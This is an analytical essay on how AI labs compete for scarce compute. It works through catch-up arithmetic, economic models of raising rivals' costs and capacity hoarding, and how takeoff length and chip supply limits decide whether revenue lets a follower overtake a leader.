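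Labs can still overtake one another after headroom runs out, because new chips keep arriving and, where suppliers sell to the highest bidder, each lab's share of them matches its share of spending. But the leader keeps its old chips, which make up more of the total when the supply of new ones grows slowly, so it is harder for a follower to catch up.

Suppose Lab A has twice as much compute as Lab B, and Lab B wants to draw level within a year:

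| Growth in the two labs' combined compute | New chips as a share of the total at year-end | How much Lab B must outspend Lab A on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2-fold | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 1.69-fold | 41% | 2.9 to 1 |

The last row is based on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips also keep improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power produced grows about 1.69-fold a year.

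Dean did not expect wafers to limit AI chips before then, because the chips would need at most about 40 per cent of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 2027. But the move to N3 had already made wafers scarce in 2026, so the slow growth in the last row could come sooner than Dean expected. It would help whichever lab has the most compute when it begins, even if another lab has higher revenue.

### Buying chips to deny them to rivals

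A leader might also buy compute partly to keep it from rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might do this. A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it instead makes the competitor's inputs more expensive, the competitor sells less and the company can profit right away by raising its own prices, even if the competitor stays in business.

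The strategy also raises the leader's own costs, so it works only if the market price rises by more. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant company faces many small rivals, and the strategy is profitable if

rise in the leader's average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

where σ is the leader's market share, ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent, and ε_s is the percentage by which rivals increase their output. The right-hand side is the rise in the market price when the leader keeps its output the same.

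Suppose Lab A has half the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. The denominator is then 2. If Lab A's buying raises the price of compute by $1 per unit, the price of AI services rises by 50 cents.

- If Lab A buys all its compute at the new price, its costs rise by the full $1 and it loses money.
- If fixed-price contracts cover 80 per cent of its compute, its average cost rises by only 20 cents. It comes out ahead as long as the extra chips cost it less than 30 cents per unit it sells.
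- If customers are more sensitive to price and ε is 3, the price of AI services rises by only 25 cents, which leaves 5 cents to pay for the extra chips.

A lab that signed long contracts early therefore stands to gain the most from a price rise that hurts its rivals. But token prices fell steeply in 2026, which suggests that customers switch readily between models. This makes the last case the most realistic.

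Salop's *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (2005) distinguishes two reasons a company might buy more of an input than it otherwise would. It may want to drive out other buyers so that it can later pay suppliers less, or to raise rivals' costs so that it can charge its customers more. The company usually uses what it buys, and Salop reserves the term "naked overbuying" for the unusual case in which a company buys an input only to deny it to rivals and then throws it away.

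A company can shut out rivals even without buying the input. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a classic antitrust case in which the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a contract that forbids a cloud company from serving another lab.

### A model in which one company hoards

Salop and Scheffman assume that one company is already dominant. Eső, Nocke and White (2010) asked in *Competition for scarce resources* whether competition for a scarce input could make one of several identical companies dominant.

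The model has two stages. Companies first divide a fixed amount of production capacity in the way that maximises their combined profits, as they would after an efficient auction or free bargaining. Each then decides how much to produce, up to its capacity, and the market price depends on their total output. A company's cost per extra unit rises as it produces more, so two medium-sized companies can make a given quantity more cheaply than a large one and a small one.

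Take two companies. The market price is 90 minus their total output, and a company that makes q units has costs of q²/2. The best division for the companies depends on how much capacity there is:

| Total capacity | First company | Second company | Capacity left idle | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 44 | 15 | 29 | 4 | 40 | 50 |
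| 60 | 15 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

Below 42 units of capacity, the companies produce so little that the price is already high, and they gain most by splitting capacity equally, which keeps costs down. Above 42 units, using all the capacity would push the price too low. The companies then do better if one of them takes the surplus and leaves it idle, because a smaller company with spare capacity would use it.

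Companies therefore end up equal when capacity is severely scarce, but one company hoards it when scarcity is milder. Extra capacity can even reduce output. At 42 units of capacity, an equal split yields an output of 42, but just above that level output falls to 40. In a 2007 draft of the paper, Eső and colleagues prove that a dominant company remains even when the number of competitors is unlimited. They give the example of large British petrol companies that bought filling stations and filled the underground tanks with concrete.

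The threshold rises with demand. If demand grows so that the price becomes 100 minus output, the threshold is 46.7 units instead of 42. A total capacity of 44, which previously produced a hoarder, is then split equally and fully used. In this model, companies become more equal in a boom, and in a slump one of them can pull ahead by absorbing what the others give up.

This is the opposite of the usual worry about AI chips. The 2026 shortage would fall in the upper rows of the table, where nobody hoards. Hoarding would become a risk after supply catches up with demand, when a rich lab can collect spare capacity.

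### How well the model fits AI chips

It is reasonable to treat the total supply of AI chips as fixed in 2027, because manufacturers have already sold much of that year's output. This assumption fits later years poorly, since prepayments and long contracts can lead suppliers to build more.

The way the model divides capacity is a poor match for the actual market. TSMC rations its wafers, and most of the chips belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rather than to independent labs. According to Epoch AI, these five companies owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nothing in their contracts with the labs is designed to maximise the labs' combined profits.

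Suppliers also sell capacity in many separate deals over several years. Eső and colleagues point out that selling units one at a time could prevent the worst outcome, in which one company buys everything, at least when costs don't rise with output. That company would have to outbid its rivals for every unit, each time paying what a first unit would be worth to one of them. Those payments would add up to more than the monopoly could earn.

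The assumption of rising costs matters most, because the equal split depends on it. AI may work the other way, since a lab pays once to train a model and can then serve any number of customers with it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel says there seem to be "such strong economies of scale for intelligence" that he worries about concentrated power. Eső and colleagues find that, with constant costs, one company ends up with everything as soon as capacity exceeds what a monopolist would use. With economies of scale, even severe scarcity might favour one lab, so the model's reassuring result about shortages is the part that fits AI least.

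Finally, a lab with more chips than it needs for customers can use them for research. It has little reason to leave any idle, and an outsider would struggle to tell hoarding from an ambitious research programme.

### Why hoarding would probably fail

Leaving compute idle is expensive. Suppose two labs each serve customers with five gigawatts and earn $15 billion a year per gigawatt. Lab A rents another gigawatt, which Lab B would otherwise have used, for $10 billion a year and switches it off. Customers now have ten gigawatts instead of eleven. If they cut their use by 1.5 per cent for each one per cent rise in price, the price rises by 6.6 per cent and Lab A earns an extra $4.9 billion a year, less than half the rent. The plan breaks even only if customers are about half as sensitive to price.

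If Lab A uses the gigawatt instead, it earns $15 billion and keeps $5 billion after rent, and Lab B still doesn't have the chips. Lab A then has 1.2 times as much compute as Lab B, rather than 0.83 times as much. Once the labs run out of headroom, ordinary growth at one lab unintentionally keeps chips from another. This seems a more likely way for a leader to exclude its rivals than deliberate hoarding.

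Suppliers would also resist, because a chip designer with one dominant customer has to accept that customer's terms. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia's Jensen Huang is financing smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar" market. TSMC's checks on data-centre construction would make it hard to stockpile chips with nowhere to run them. But Patel's own forecast for 2028 implies a limit to what suppliers can achieve by seeking many customers, since smaller cloud companies may stay independent and still rent most of their chips to the same two labs.

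Competition law protects rivals less than it appears to. The legal scholar Liebeler, replying to supporters of the raising-rivals'-costs theory, pointed out that American courts had come to require proof of harm to competition in the market, not just to a competitor. A lab would take a serious legal risk if it switched off a rented data centre or paid a cloud company to refuse a rival, but if it bought every chip it could find and trained models on them, it could argue that it was competing.

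### If takeoff takes months

A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI does so much AI research that AI development speeds up sharply. Whether revenue matters during a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the 12 to 18 months between ordering compute and using it.

Suppose takeoff begins when Lab A has six gigawatts and Lab B has four, and their combined capacity doubles every year. Existing contracts give Lab A three-fifths of the capacity that arrives in the first year. Lab B has much higher revenue and outspends Lab A two to one on new orders, which take a year to arrive.

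| Time since takeoff began | Lab A | Lab B | Lab A's compute relative to Lab B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 GW | 4 GW | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 8.5 GW | 5.7 GW | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 12 GW | 8 GW | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 18.7 GW | 21.3 GW | 0.88 |
| 3 years | 32 GW | 48 GW | 0.67 |

If takeoff lasts six months, Lab B's higher revenue doesn't change any of the figures in the table. Lab B could try to rent chips that are already running at short notice. A deal the size of Anthropic's first one with SpaceX, about 0.3 gigawatts, would cut Lab A's lead from 1.5 to 1.4. Chip owners might refuse even a deal of that size if they thought their chips were about to become far more valuable.

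Lab B would do better to move chips from serving customers to research. If each lab uses 30 per cent of its compute to serve customers, Lab A has 5.9 gigawatts for research after six months. Lab B could have 5.7 gigawatts if it stopped serving customers altogether. It would lose its revenue, but it could buy little compute with that revenue in six months anyway. Lab A could do the same and restore its lead.

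The labs differ in how much research compute they could gain by no longer serving customers. On Downing's figures, Anthropic would increase its research compute by less than half. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it could have about doubled its research compute. A lab with many customers thus has a reserve of compute it could move to research, which a comparison of research budgets would miss. Part of that reserve may be disappearing. 许 reports Patel's view that the labs are already putting most of their new compute into research because they expect a higher return there than from selling tokens.

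Dean's forecast describes such a short takeoff. By the end of 2027, the leading lab has about 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 5 per cent at the end of 2024. It uses 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. It uses another 35 per cent for research experiments and 20 per cent to produce training data. Most of the chips for a takeoff in 2027 would have to be ordered in 2026 or earlier.

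Dean says that this part of the forecast depends on the scenario's very fast progress in AI. The estimates of chip supply are better supported and have proved fairly accurate. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold.

### If takeoff takes years

Over three years, the same revenue lead turns Lab B's deficit into a large advantage. In the example, Lab B passes Lab A after about 20 months. If new orders took 18 months to arrive instead of 12, this would take about 26 months.

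The growth rate of supply matters more than the delivery delay. If the labs' combined capacity grew by only 25 per cent a year, Lab B would need just over three years to catch up, even if orders arrived after 12 months. A slow takeoff therefore favours the lab with more revenue only if suppliers can keep expanding.

In a podcast interview, Dylan Patel argued that ASML would be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. Longport's report on the interview puts ASML's output of extreme-ultraviolet machines at about 70 a year, rising to 80 the next year and barely more than 100 by 2030. The specialised suppliers of the machines' lenses and light sources are also slow to expand. Chip production can still grow, because each new machine adds to those already running and each generation of chips gets more computing out of a wafer. But the slow growth in machine numbers makes a return to threefold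 growth late in the decade unlikely, however much the labs offer to pay.

Lab B would also have to keep its revenue lead for most of that time, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in 2026 may have lasted only about eight months. But a lab can use one good year to secure contracts for several later years, as Anthropic did.

### Better algorithms and AI-run factories

AI that improves itself might also loosen the limit on compute. Dwarkesh Patel says that if a new model gets the same result with less computing, its developer has in effect "created more compute". Lab B, with two-thirds of Lab A's chips, could catch up by making its software 1.5 times as efficient as Lab A's.

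But Lab A is more likely to find those improvements first, because it can run more experiments. Tadepalli's formula implies that 1.5 times as much research compute with the same labour makes software progress about 20 per cent faster. If Lab B's efficiency improves tenfold during takeoff, Lab A's improves about sixteenfold, and its combined lead in chips and software grows from 1.5 times to about 2.4 times. The formula's exponents are assumptions, and the gap would be smaller if Lab B could copy Lab A's methods. The calculation still shows that better algorithms do not automatically help the follower. They also make each chip more valuable, as Dwarkesh Patel notes, so they don't end the competition for chips.

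AI could also design better chips, but Dean expects this to raise the average chip's performance for its size by only about 9 per cent by 2027, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Most of that gain comes from chips specialised for running models, and the new designs still can't be made until TSMC has room for them on its production lines.

AI-run factories could matter more, because they might raise output from existing machines or shorten construction. Dean's forecast ends too early to test this, and today's build times are a poor guide to what much more capable AI could do. But someone would still have to make and install the equipment. If AI cut the time to build a memory plant from two years to one, the new plant would open too late for a six-month takeoff but early enough to matter in a three-year one.
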